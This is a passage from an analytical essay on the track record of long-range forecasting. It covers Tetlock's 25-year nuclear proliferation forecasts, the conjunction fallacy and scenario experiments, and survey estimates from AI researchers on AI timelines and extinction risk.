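The ranking reflects differences in documents and subjects as well as methods. Sixty of the 61 expert forecasts came from Gordon and Helmer's study, so the last row provides very little evidence about panels in general. The trend forecasts in the first two rows came from only four documents, two about space, one about food and agriculture, and one about urban and rural population. Population and space may have been easier to forecast than other subjects, because population changes slowly and NASA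 could help make its own space forecasts come true.

Mullins reports that every method beat random guessing, but her figures do not support this for expert panels. She estimated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time, and expert forecasts succeeded 17% of the time after she removed outliers. She tested statistically whether each method was clearly worse than guessing. Expert forecasts were not, which she took to mean that they were better. The four other methods in the table beat her estimate. However, the estimate depends on assumptions about when events could have happened, and Muehlhauser finds it unconvincing.

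The scoring rule also produced some odd results. A 1978 forecast that 55.2% of working-age Canadian women would have jobs in 1990 was scored as a failure, although the actual figure was 58.5%, which most people would call a near miss. It failed because Mullins's team treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, and the share had already reached 55% in 1985, just outside the permitted period. A prediction that fusion power would *not* be a significant source of energy in 2000 does not fit this rule, because it names no event that could happen early or late.

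Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) also found that quantitative methods were the most accurate in an earlier study of about 300 technology forecasts, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. Expert forecasts came true more often than others when the date was ignored, so Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. Later figures from Mullins, one of the co-authors, conflict with the conclusion about experts. Only about a third of the events in the expert forecasts had happened at all, compared with half or more for each of the other main methods. Nearly all of those expert forecasts came from one study, so neither result is conclusive.

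The two studies also differ on whether accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead. Fye and colleagues found that shorter-term forecasts were more accurate. Mullins found success rates of 34% for forecasts of ten years, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer periods. But she allowed an error of three years in a ten-year forecast and nine years in a thirty-year forecast, so the similar success rates mean that errors in years grew with the length of the forecast.

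### Forecasts that carried probabilities

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, avoided many of these problems by asking for probabilities from the start. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he gave experts questions with a fixed set of possible answers, such as whether a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over the next five years. Random guessing gives each of three answers a one-in-three chance, so Tetlock had a baseline for every question.

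Experts did little or no better on their own subjects than people from other fields did, and they had trouble beating simple extrapolation from past frequencies. But the book did not show that they were no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, as reviewers often reported, or that accuracy collapses after a few years. The experts' scores, which Open Philanthropy reproduces from the book, were modest but only slightly worse for longer-term forecasts, most of which were for three to five years ahead. Their probabilities accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes one or two years ahead and about 13% in the longer-term forecasts. The average gap between their probabilities and the actual frequencies was about 15 percentage points in the short term and 16 in the longer term.

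Tetlock had also asked a few questions about much longer periods, in 1988 and 1997. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, after the last 25-year period ended in 2022. They chose changes in national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons because both happen slowly, which they say gave forecasters a sporting chance. For nuclear weapons, forecasters estimated how likely each country on a list was to declare itself a nuclear power, backed by at least one verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years.

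The scores below measure how well forecasters separated the cases where a change happened from those where it did not. For nuclear weapons, the score is the chance that forecasters gave a randomly chosen country that went nuclear a higher probability of doing so than a randomly chosen country that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The figures come from *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply by Tetlock and his co-authors to three commentators.

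| | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders, both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation were almost as accurate 25 years ahead as five years ahead, and their lead over generalists grew with the time horizon. Specialists had no such lead in forecasts about borders, where accuracy fell much faster.

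Forecasters can get a high score of this kind just by ranking the countries in the right order, so their probabilities need a separate check. On average, specialists gave India, Pakistan and North Korea, all of which went nuclear, a 71% to 75% chance of doing so within 25 years. Generalists gave them 51% to 54%. Across all 23 countries, the average forecasts have a Brier score of about 0.03 for specialists and 0.055 for generalists. Someone who knew that three of the countries would go nuclear, but not which, could have given each one 13% and got a worse score of about 0.11. The specialists' probabilities add up to 3.8 new nuclear powers and the generalists' to 4.0, both slightly above the actual three.

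This is the best evidence that anyone can forecast important political events 25 years ahead, but it depends on only three countries. Two of them, India and Pakistan, tested nuclear weapons within weeks of each other in May 1998, so their outcomes were hardly independent. All three were also already widely suspected of seeking nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge small samples, a crude definition of expertise, a flawed probability scale and a schedule that gave people little time to think. They present the study as a reason for further work and don't claim to have settled the debate.

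The result could have been very different if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons. Specialists gave this a 52% chance, but it did not happen. An Iranian bomb alone would have increased their lead over generalists. But if it had led other Middle Eastern countries to build their own, the lead would have quickly disappeared, because specialists gave countries such as Saudi Arabia and Egypt very low probabilities of doing so.

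Sanctions or the threat of force may also have kept Iran from building a bomb, in which case forecasters who gave a reasonable warning are now judged wrong. The National Academies, in *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), consider accuracy desirable but not always necessary for a forecast to succeed. That is true of warnings, but poor forecasters can also use it to excuse their mistakes.

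The political scientist Daniel Treisman, one of the commentators, suggests why nuclear weapons were easier to forecast than borders. A country needs certain technology, money and a political motive to build a bomb, so specialists can check a short list of conditions. Borders change for many different reasons, and few people understand the politics of Sri Lanka, Nigeria and Spain equally well. Treisman expects expertise to help most when a process is regular enough to learn but not so regular that everyone can see the pattern. The social consequences of a new technology are probably more like border changes than nuclear weapons, because they can come about in many ways and forecasters don't start with a short list of possibilities.

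Long periods also test whether people understand how risk accumulates. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance in the next five years and expects the risk to stay the same afterwards. Over 25 years, which is five such periods, the probability should be:

1 − (1 − 0.10)⁵ = 0.41

Many people raise their estimate too little, perhaps to 15%, because they think of the country as "fairly unlikely" to act and hardly consider the length of the period. Others add the probabilities, which gives 50% here and would pass 100% after ten periods. Someone can therefore understand a danger well and still forecast it poorly over a long period.

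The Good Judgment Project, a tournament that Tetlock later helped to run, asked mainly about events one to six months away. Ordinary participants did roughly no better than chance about 375 days before a question closed. The best participants, known as superforecasters, did much better than chance at that point, and were about as accurate as they were 125 days before closing. Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with a slow decline in accuracy over longer periods. The result is only weak evidence for such a decline, because the data stop after about a year and the score depends heavily on which questions the organisers chose.

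### What people expected of the telephone

Most of the forecasts discussed so far were about whether an invention would appear, a quantity would reach some level or a state would take a particular step. The MIT political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool studied forecasts of a technology's consequences. For *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), he and his students collected predictions made between 1876 and 1940 about how the telephone would affect cities, business, crime and everyday life, and compared them with what later happened.

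Some early predictions about the telephone were impressive. In 1878, when most telephones connected two fixed places, Alexander Graham Bell described a network in which wires from homes and shops would meet at a central office and longer lines would join the cities. In 1908 John Carty, AT&T's chief engineer, argued that the telephone had made skyscrapers practical. Without it, he said, messengers would need so many lifts that little space would be left for offices. H. G. Wells expected the telephone to help people move out of crowded cities. Pool concluded that the telephone had helped cities to grow both upwards, as Carty argued, and outwards, as Wells expected.

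Other people misjudged the telephone badly. William Preece, an engineer at the British Post Office, told a parliamentary committee in 1879 that Britain needed telephones less than America did because it had plenty of messenger boys. The telegraph company Western Union declined to buy Bell's patent for $100,000. In *Lack of imagination can stifle progress*, the economist Nathan Rosenberg uses that refusal as an example of how often people misjudge the social and economic effects of inventions. Systematic collections like Pool's are useful because anecdotes about the same technology can make forecasting look either reliable or unreliable.

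Pool found that the better forecasters combined technical knowledge with an analysis of costs and markets. This is plausible, but their skill is hard to separate from their influence on the outcome. Bell and the AT&T engineers helped to build the network they described, so their success partly shows that they could carry out a plan. Pool's team also knew the outcomes when they interpreted old and sometimes vague statements. Even a clear prediction about suburbs is difficult to score, because historians have to decide how much suburban growth was due to the telephone and how much to trams and cars.

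Scored forecasts offer only weak evidence that people usually foresee a technology better than its effects, though many people suspect this and it was true of the early promoters of the car. In Mullins's sample, 37% of forecasts about technology succeeded, compared with 19% of those about the economy. But forecasts about population, which also concern society, did best at 41%. Many of the economic forecasts were about quantities such as national income, not the effects of any particular technology, and more than half came from games and scenarios.

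The pattern makes logical sense, because any step between a capability and its consequences can fail. Testing it properly would require forecasts by the same people about both what a technology would do and what it would change. Pool's study comes closest, and it found enough good social forecasts to cast doubt on the idea that social effects are always unforeseeable.

### Why the record is hard to learn from

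Muehlhauser looked for a large and varied set of forecasts of ten years or more, to judge how far long-range forecasts can be trusted. He reports in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that he could not find one without serious flaws. Tetlock's research came closest, but its 25-year results were not yet available.

Vague wording is the most obvious problem when checking old forecasts. A 1964 forecast said that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet met this description in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of users. A 1980 forecast is easier to check because it gave a number. It said that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was about 4% too high. Forecasters can reduce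 the problem of vague wording by naming judges in advance and predicting what those judges will decide, though this takes effort and somebody has to be available to judge decades later.

Past forecasters also rarely stated how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. Muehlhauser had to infer Kahn and Wiener's confidence from a few remarks. Most of the documents he saw either gave no confidence levels or used words like "likely", which people interpret in very different ways.

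A success rate is also a poor measure of skill without a baseline. Someone who correctly predicts a third of a list of surprising inventions may have far more insight than someone who correctly predicts that the Sun will rise and that the world will still have cars in ten years. To judge skill, researchers need to know what ordinary educated people expected at the time, or what a simple trend line would have given, but nobody recorded either for most old forecasts.

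Finally, most forecasters had little reason to care about accuracy. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the best-known long-range studies ever went back to check them. A forecaster who expects no check may gain more from a striking prediction than from a cautious one. The old record may therefore underestimate how accurate people could be if they tried hard, although it probably describes quite well what they publish when they don't expect anyone to check.

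Even a clear difference in accuracy would not show what caused it. Mullins's trend forecasters may have used a better method, chosen easier subjects or been more careful, and only an experiment that assigns methods at random could separate these explanations. Old forecasts may also be a poor guide to the accuracy of current ones, because today's forecasters can use research on calibration that Kahn and Wiener lacked.

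Open Philanthropy was involved in much of this research. It paid for Mullins's study, helped to fund the analysis of Tetlock's 25-year forecasts and employed Muehlhauser. Its grants depend partly on long-range forecasts, so it had an interest in the findings, but Muehlhauser's largely negative conclusion suggests that this interest did not determine his.

### Karnofsky's more favourable reading

Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, reached a more encouraging conclusion in *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022). He wanted to test people whose predictions somewhat resembled today's predictions about AI, who had probably thought about them carefully, and who were not famous merely for having been right. He chose the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and asked Arb Research, a consultancy, to collect and score their predictions.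 Excluding ambiguous predictions, Asimov and Clarke were right a little less than half the time and Heinlein about a third of the time.

Karnofsky thought this record was about what one would expect from a reasonably thoughtful person attempting an unfamiliar task. Some successes were specific, such as Asimov's 1964 prediction of telephones with screens that people would also use to study documents and read passages from books. Karnofsky argued that the main predictions about transformative AI are probably better bets than the writers' were, partly because they draw on systematic surveys. He thought that even if they were only equally good, they would justify giving AI much more attention.

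The software engineer Dan Luu disagreed. In *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, he reviewed the predictions of well-known futurists and judged their record quite bad overall. He also took it as evidence against present-day attempts to predict what humanity will face decades from now. Part of the dispute is about scoring, since Arb did its work in about eight weeks and readers have questioned some of its verdicts. Another part is about whom to count, since three thoughtful novelists and a selection of professional futurists are both small samples that don't represent everyone who makes such forecasts.

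*Charitable reads of anti AGI x risk arguments* raises a more useful objection, that the score mixes general predictions with specific ones. The writers' general predictions did well, but their detailed scenarios did poorly. Asimov, for example, expected that by 2020 or earlier there would be settlements on the Moon, nearly unlimited energy from fusion and household appliances powered by radioactive material, and Clarke imagined flying cars and people directing their own dreams. A claim that AI will have important economic effects resembles the general predictions, whereas a claim that an AI system will seek power in a particular way resembles the detailed scenarios.

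Karnofsky can reply that forecasts need not have a good record to justify some preparation. By the break-even calculations for the invented ministry, even a one-in-three chance that AI will transform society within decades would be enough. He can add that forecasts about computers did better than those about other technologies in both Albright's study and that of Fye and colleagues. But the successful forecasts in Albright's study include the spread of computers and communication networks, while RAND's panel predicted machine intelligence decades too early. A government deciding how to prepare also needs to know which dangers to expect and in what order, the kind of detail Asimov and Clarke most often got wrong.

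## Experiments on what scenarios do to judgement

Asimov's and Clarke's detailed predictions had a mathematical disadvantage compared with their general ones, because the probabilities of a scenario's steps multiply. A ten-step story whose steps are each 80% likely, given the earlier ones, has about an 11% chance of coming true (0.8¹⁰). Adding an eleventh step cannot raise that chance, but it often makes the story easier to believe by helping to explain the other steps.

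The 11% is the chance of that exact story. Its ending may be much more likely, since other chains of events could lead to it. To judge how likely the ending is, a reader would have to think of those other chains and add their probabilities, which experiments suggest people do badly.

### The conjunction fallacy

Two events together cannot be more likely than either one alone. Judging otherwise is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman, the psychologists who named it, reported in *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning* (1983) that professional forecasters are prone to it too. They questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work.

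One group of forecasters estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would completely suspend diplomatic relations, both in 1983. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high. Another question asked of the forecasters and one asked of 245 Canadian students gave similar results.

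| Who judged | Outcome | Outcome alone | Added cause | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US and Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |
| Students | Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | Earthquake in California | 3.1% |

(The averages are geometric means, which a few very high answers affect less than they affect an ordinary average.)

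Different people saw the two versions, so no single forecaster contradicted himself. Those asked only about diplomatic relations may not have thought of Poland, in which case their estimate was too low and the other group's may have been reasonable. The two estimates cannot both be right, but the experiment does not show which group made the mistake. As the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, the experiment does rule out the innocent explanation that people took "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion", because nobody saw both statements.

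In other tests, each person compared both statements. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man chosen at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55. The second cannot be more likely, but 58% chose it. In another group, where the age belonged to a different man, only 29% made the mistake. The link between age and heart attacks evidently caused much of the error.

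Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has occurred than how likely both are. If an invasion of Poland has a 1% chance and would lead to a suspension of relations 30% of the time, the chance of both is 0.3%. A forecaster who starts from 30% and adjusts downwards may settle on an estimate that is much too high.

They also warn that scenarios make an outcome that needs a series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways. A plan usually needs a series of likely steps to succeed, but it can fail in many ways that are each unlikely. The ten-step story has an 89% chance of going wrong somewhere, but each way it could go wrong is harder to picture than the story itself. Montgomery and Nelson apply the finding to scenarios about AI and security, and expect such scenarios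 to seem more likely the more events they contain.

### Tetlock's experts and the unpacking effect

Scenario consultants encourage their clients to imagine more futures and work out how each could come about. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock described what happened when political experts did this in exercises on topics including the Japanese economy and whether Canada would break up.

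The experts' first estimates for Canada added up to 100%, as they should. The experts then judged many specific futures, which combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of hostility. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, that the new estimates added up to 158% on average. The economist Bryan Caplan adds on Econlib (2006) that the exercise made experts raise their probabilities for events that did not happen.

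This is an example of the *unpacking effect*. People usually give an event a higher total probability when they judge a list of the ways it could happen than when they judge it as a whole. "Canada breaks up" is vague, but once an expert pictures Quebec leaving, the Atlantic provinces staying with Ontario and Alberta turning towards the United States, each part seems a few per cent likely. While picturing Alberta's departure, the expert has trouble keeping in mind all the ways Canada could stay together, and doesn't lower the estimate for that outcome enough to compensate.

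The experts most affected were those Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories. They usually forecast better than hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea. But Collins reports that in the Canadian exercise the foxes' probability estimates added up to 209%. Caplan says the worst affected were foxes judging their own specialty. They were open-minded enough to take each future seriously and knew enough to think of reasons it might happen. Hedgehogs dismissed futures that did not fit their theory. Tetlock and Lebow, in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001, online 2017), found a similar difference in judgements about the past. Experts with strong theoretical commitments were more likely to reject claims that history had nearly turned out differently.

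Scaling the estimates down until they add up to 100% does not restore the original judgement. Suppose an expert first gives a break-up a probability of 20% and continued unity 80%. She then divides the break-up into five versions at 12% each, which makes 60%, and unity into seven versions at 14% each, which makes 98%. The total is 158%. After scaling, the break-up has a probability of 60/158, or about 38%, almost twice her first estimate. If she had divided the break-up into more versions, the figure would probably have been higher.

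Tetlock's foxes also did not return to their first estimates after this correction, and Collins reports that their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. A change of this size can alter a decision. In the two-future version of the invented ministry's problem, raising the probability of rapid AI progress from 15% to 30% would change the best choice from waiting to moderate preparation.

Two exercises are weak evidence that imagining more futures makes forecasts worse. Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty in 1995 by only about one percentage point. If a few more had voted the other way and Canada had then broken up, the experts who raised their estimates would have looked perceptive. The sum of 158% would still have been an error, because at most one of the futures could happen.

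### Experiments that found benefits

Studies of how scenarios affect people's choices have found more favourable results. In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) ran an experiment with 252 graduate management students on framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described differently. For example, a manager might accept a plan that "saves 200 of 600 jobs" but reject one that "loses 400 of 600". Scenario planning reduced this bias. It also improved the quality of decisions more than traditional strategy tools did, although the students rated their own decisions.

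*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports on day-long workshops for American transport agencies, where executives and public planners judged investments in roads, railways and ports over a 30-year horizon. The participants answered the same questions before reading a scenario, after working with one, and after discussing the whole set.

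Before and after the third workshop, 27 experts chose how firmly to commit money to 13 types of infrastructure. They could fund specific projects immediately, the least flexible option, or choose one of three more flexible strategies. Beforehand, they chose the least flexible option in 65% of their 351 answers. Afterwards, they chose it in 50%, and the second most flexible option rose from 12% to 23% of answers.

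The workshops had no control group, because the agencies wanted every participant's advice. A day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. The questionnaire also identified the more flexible strategies, which may have hinted at the answer the organisers hoped for. Each expert gave 13 answers, so the 351 answers are much weaker evidence than one answer each from 351 people. Flexibility is also not always better, because it can delay projects that would be useful in every future.

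The other two workshops also produced evidence of a distortion. The organisers assigned experts to scenarios at random after grouping them by type of employer. When experts in the second workshop changed their minds about an investment, 63% of the changes were in its favour if it had proved useful in their scenario, and 69% were against it if it had proved wasteful. A randomly assigned scenario is no evidence about which future will arrive, so experts with different scenarios had little reason to change their minds in different directions. But the experts' own votes determined which investments counted as useful, so some of the pattern may reflect opinions they would have formed anyway.

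Experiments have found conflicting effects of scenarios on confidence. Phadnis and colleagues found only three earlier experiments on how scenario planning affects managers' judgement, all with students. In Paul Schoemaker's 1993 experiment, business students became less confident after using scenarios, giving wider ranges for quantities such as profit margins. In Kuhn and Sniezek's 1996 experiment, psychology students became more confident in their forecasts for the next five decades, on questions such as Chicago's murder rate. Phadnis and colleagues, who worked with experts, found almost no average change in confidence. In their second workshop, 69% of the judgements changed after the experts had seen all the scenarios, but average confidence stayed at 81%. The student results may differ because the business students knew their subjects better than the psychology students did, or because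 only Kuhn and Sniezek used a control group.

Scenarios may also help people abandon a failing plan. *Overcoming strategic persistence* reports an experiment with a business game in which players had to change a previously successful strategy to win. Those who imagined several futures were better at switching, though the effect depended on how well they had been doing before.

Scenarios can help people notice more futures and reconsider their options while also making them overestimate how likely each future is, as happened in Istanbul and in Tetlock's exercises. Tversky and Kahneman themselves thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities.

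The good and bad effects of scenarios may have the same cause. If a workshop makes every future seem more likely, a flexible investment looks more attractive because it suits more of them. Phadnis and colleagues did not ask the experts how likely each scenario was, so their results cannot show whether the experts had learned to value flexibility or had only come to overestimate the chance of needing it.

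### Vivid stories and readers of AI scenarios

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write stories with an AI system about their own lives under a particular policy future. They ran one experiment on science funding, with 1,007 participants, and another on satellite cybersecurity, with 894. The risk felt closer to people who co-wrote a story than to people who read an expert's account of it, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. If the answers followed a bell curve, the typical co-writer felt closer to the risk than about 64% of the readers did.

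Co-writing with the AI system might make people overestimate a risk as well as care about it, though a risk can feel close without seeming likely. The system mostly supplied concrete detail, and added detail is what raised the forecasters' estimates in Istanbul. Montgomery and Nelson warn that frightening scenarios can make people stop considering probability, and they expect AI doomsday stories to have this effect on planners.

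In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) randomly assigned each of 111 AI experts one of four texts. One was from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of AI in the near future, and another was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with statements such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". About 28 people read each text, so only a large difference between the texts' effects would be easy to detect. The texts also differ in their authors and arguments, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of telling a story.

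*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes a group that reads articles about severe, large-scale risks from AI. The researchers added this group mainly to check that a single reading session can change opinions at all. Neither design compares a detailed AI scenario with a bare statement of its outcome, as the Istanbul experiment did for diplomatic relations.

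### Proposed remedies

The traditional remedy is to present several scenarios at once. This stops readers from seeing only one future, but Tetlock's experts considered many futures and still overestimated their combined probability. Montgomery and Nelson say that decision-makers often fixate on one scenario even when they receive several. The scenarios in a set can also share an assumption. Montgomery and Nelson cite psychologist Nancy Kanwisher's finding that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States.

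Training seems to help a little. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to a 45-minute course on scenarios, a 45-minute course on probability, or no course. The scenario course taught people to imagine more futures, avoid predicting too much change, and check that the probabilities of competing outcomes did not add up to more than 100%. The probability course taught them to look for reference classes and average several estimates.

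Forecasters who took the scenario course were more accurate overall than those who took none, and those who took the probability course did better still. The differences were small. Among people working alone, the average Brier scores for forecasts made in a question's first week were 0.44 without training, 0.41 after the scenario course and 0.40 after the probability course. (Mellers and colleagues use a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, on which answering 50% to every yes-or-no question earns 0.5.)

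So thinking about scenarios need not make forecasts worse, at least when people learn about the common errors first. The result doesn't show that the 100% rule was responsible, since the course taught several things together. The questions stayed open for only 102 days on average, and most had two possible answers, which leaves much less room for inflated estimates than questions about Canada's future did.

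In October 2020 Scoblic and Tetlock proposed a more ambitious remedy in *A Better Crystal Ball*, an article in Foreign Affairs. Planners would first write a range of scenarios, then draw short-term questions from each and have forecasters assign probabilities to the answers. Policymakers would get regular updates on which scenario seemed to be unfolding. The questions must be precise enough that everyone will later agree on the answers. *Strategic Foresight* (2021), a set of slides on the method from Treasurers Roundtable, contrasts the vague "Will I fall in love?" with the precise "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?"

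Suppose a planner considers only two futures, rapid AI progress and a plateau. She thinks that spending on AI data centres has a 90% chance of rising by half next year if progress will be rapid, and a 30% chance if it will not. Skilled forecasters give the rise a 60% chance. If *p* is the probability of rapid progress, consistency requires:

0.9*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.6

This gives *p* = 50%. If spending then rises by half, the probability of rapid progress becomes 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.6, or 75%. If it does not, the probability falls to 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.4, or 12.5%.

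Forecasting tournaments show that skilled people can forecast many events a few months ahead, which is one part of this method. They do not test the planner's 90% and 30%, which connect the short-term question to the long-term future. If the 30% should have been 50%, the same forecast of 60% would imply only a 25% chance of rapid progress. The planner can therefore get the wrong answer about AI even from a forecaster with an excellent record on data centres.

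Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried the idea in a pilot project called Foretell. The project, described in CSET's *Future Indices*, connected broad expert predictions about technology and security to specific near-term questions, which a crowd of forecasters answered. CSET quotes Scoblic, Tetlock and Mellers on the main difficulty, which is that a question precise enough to score is usually too narrow to be the one policymakers care about. Some of the claims for the method also come from people who sell it. Good Judgment, the company Tetlock co-founded, promotes the article alongside its own forecasting services.

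Tetlock and colleagues suggest that people with opposing views agree in advance how far each possible result should change their minds, and stake their reputations on following through. This would make the connections harder to adjust afterwards. In the data-centre example, someone who expects a plateau would have to accept the 30% before seeing the spending figures. Such agreements would expose people who never change their minds, but would not show that the agreed figures were right. Checking the figures requires many cases in which the long-term outcome is known, and the 30-year horizon that Phadnis and colleagues gave their transport experts will not end until about 2040.

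## Expert surveys and forecasting panels on advanced AI

Researchers ask large groups of people for probabilities about advanced AI and look for ways to check at least some of the answers early, because governments preparing for the technology cannot wait until 2040 to learn whose forecasts were right. The best-known efforts are a series of surveys of AI researchers, a 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to human survival, and a panel that has answered new questions regularly since 2025.

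### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the second and third surveys and points out that the respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

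Each respondent to a timing question gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Half are given the years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supply the probabilities. The other half are given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and supply the years. Grace and her colleagues fit a curve to each person's three points and average the curves. Newspapers quote the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

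The main questions concern two events. *High-level machine intelligence* exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labour* is possible when machines can do the same for every occupation. Both events are defined by what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
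|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

In the 2023 survey, the forecast dates for machines beating people at every task and for machines being able to take over every occupation were 69 years apart, even though occupations consist of tasks and the two should presumably arrive at about the same time. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. This probably drew their attention to the hardest occupations to automate, while "every task" stayed abstract. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which may explain a little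 more of the gap.

The question's format also affects the forecasts. In 2023, respondents who gave years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. An official who reads only "2047" would not know that two reasonable ways of asking gave dates 17 years apart.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends replacing the single date with a range that combines the forecasts for both events, giving a 20% chance that full automation is feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The range is a better summary, but it treats a possible contradiction in respondents' answers as ordinary uncertainty about the future.

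Changes between surveys are more trustworthy than the dates, because the wording stayed nearly the same. Between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT spread, the forecast date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations moved 48 years earlier. But researchers do not seem to derive these dates from progress on particular tasks. Of 18 specific tasks in both the 2016 and 2023 surveys, 15 had later dates in 2023, even though the date for all tasks had moved 14 years earlier.

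### Researchers' estimates of extinction

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies (10%), according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account. After removing people it had invited by mistake, AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses. The response rate in 2016 was 21%, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

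Respondents to one question estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The average answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents answered 1% or less and another quarter answered 25% or more.

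The doubling of the median exaggerates how much opinion changed. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them say at least 10%. The share who did rose only from 47% in 2023 to 51% across three versions of the question in 2024.

The low response rate would skew the result if worried researchers were more likely to respond. Suppose that researchers who would give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance were twice as likely to respond as the others. The 51% among respondents would then correspond to still about 34% of everyone invited. In 2023 Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates, but this does not establish whether worried and unworried researchers did.

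The AI Impacts survey probably includes too few staff of the leading AI companies, because it invites researchers who publish at conferences where those companies now publish less. Interviews cannot easily fill the gap. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes twelve interviews with current and former employees, published in 2026 by the non-profit Palisade Research. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative.

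The wording affects these answers as well. In 2023 a second group of respondents estimated the chance that human *inability to control* advanced AI would cause extinction or similar disempowerment. Since AI could cause these outcomes in other ways too, their estimates should have been no higher than the answers to the general question. Yet 51% of this group put the chance at 10% or more, compared with 47% of those asked the general question. The difference is small, but it is in the same direction as the result of the Istanbul experiment, in which naming a cause made an outcome seem more likely.

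Researchers who give extinction a high probability can still be optimistic overall. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, and almost half of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. Someone can consistently give extinction a 10% chance and worry more from day to day about disinformation, but readers who saw only one of the two studies would get very different pictures of the field depending on which one it was.

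### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

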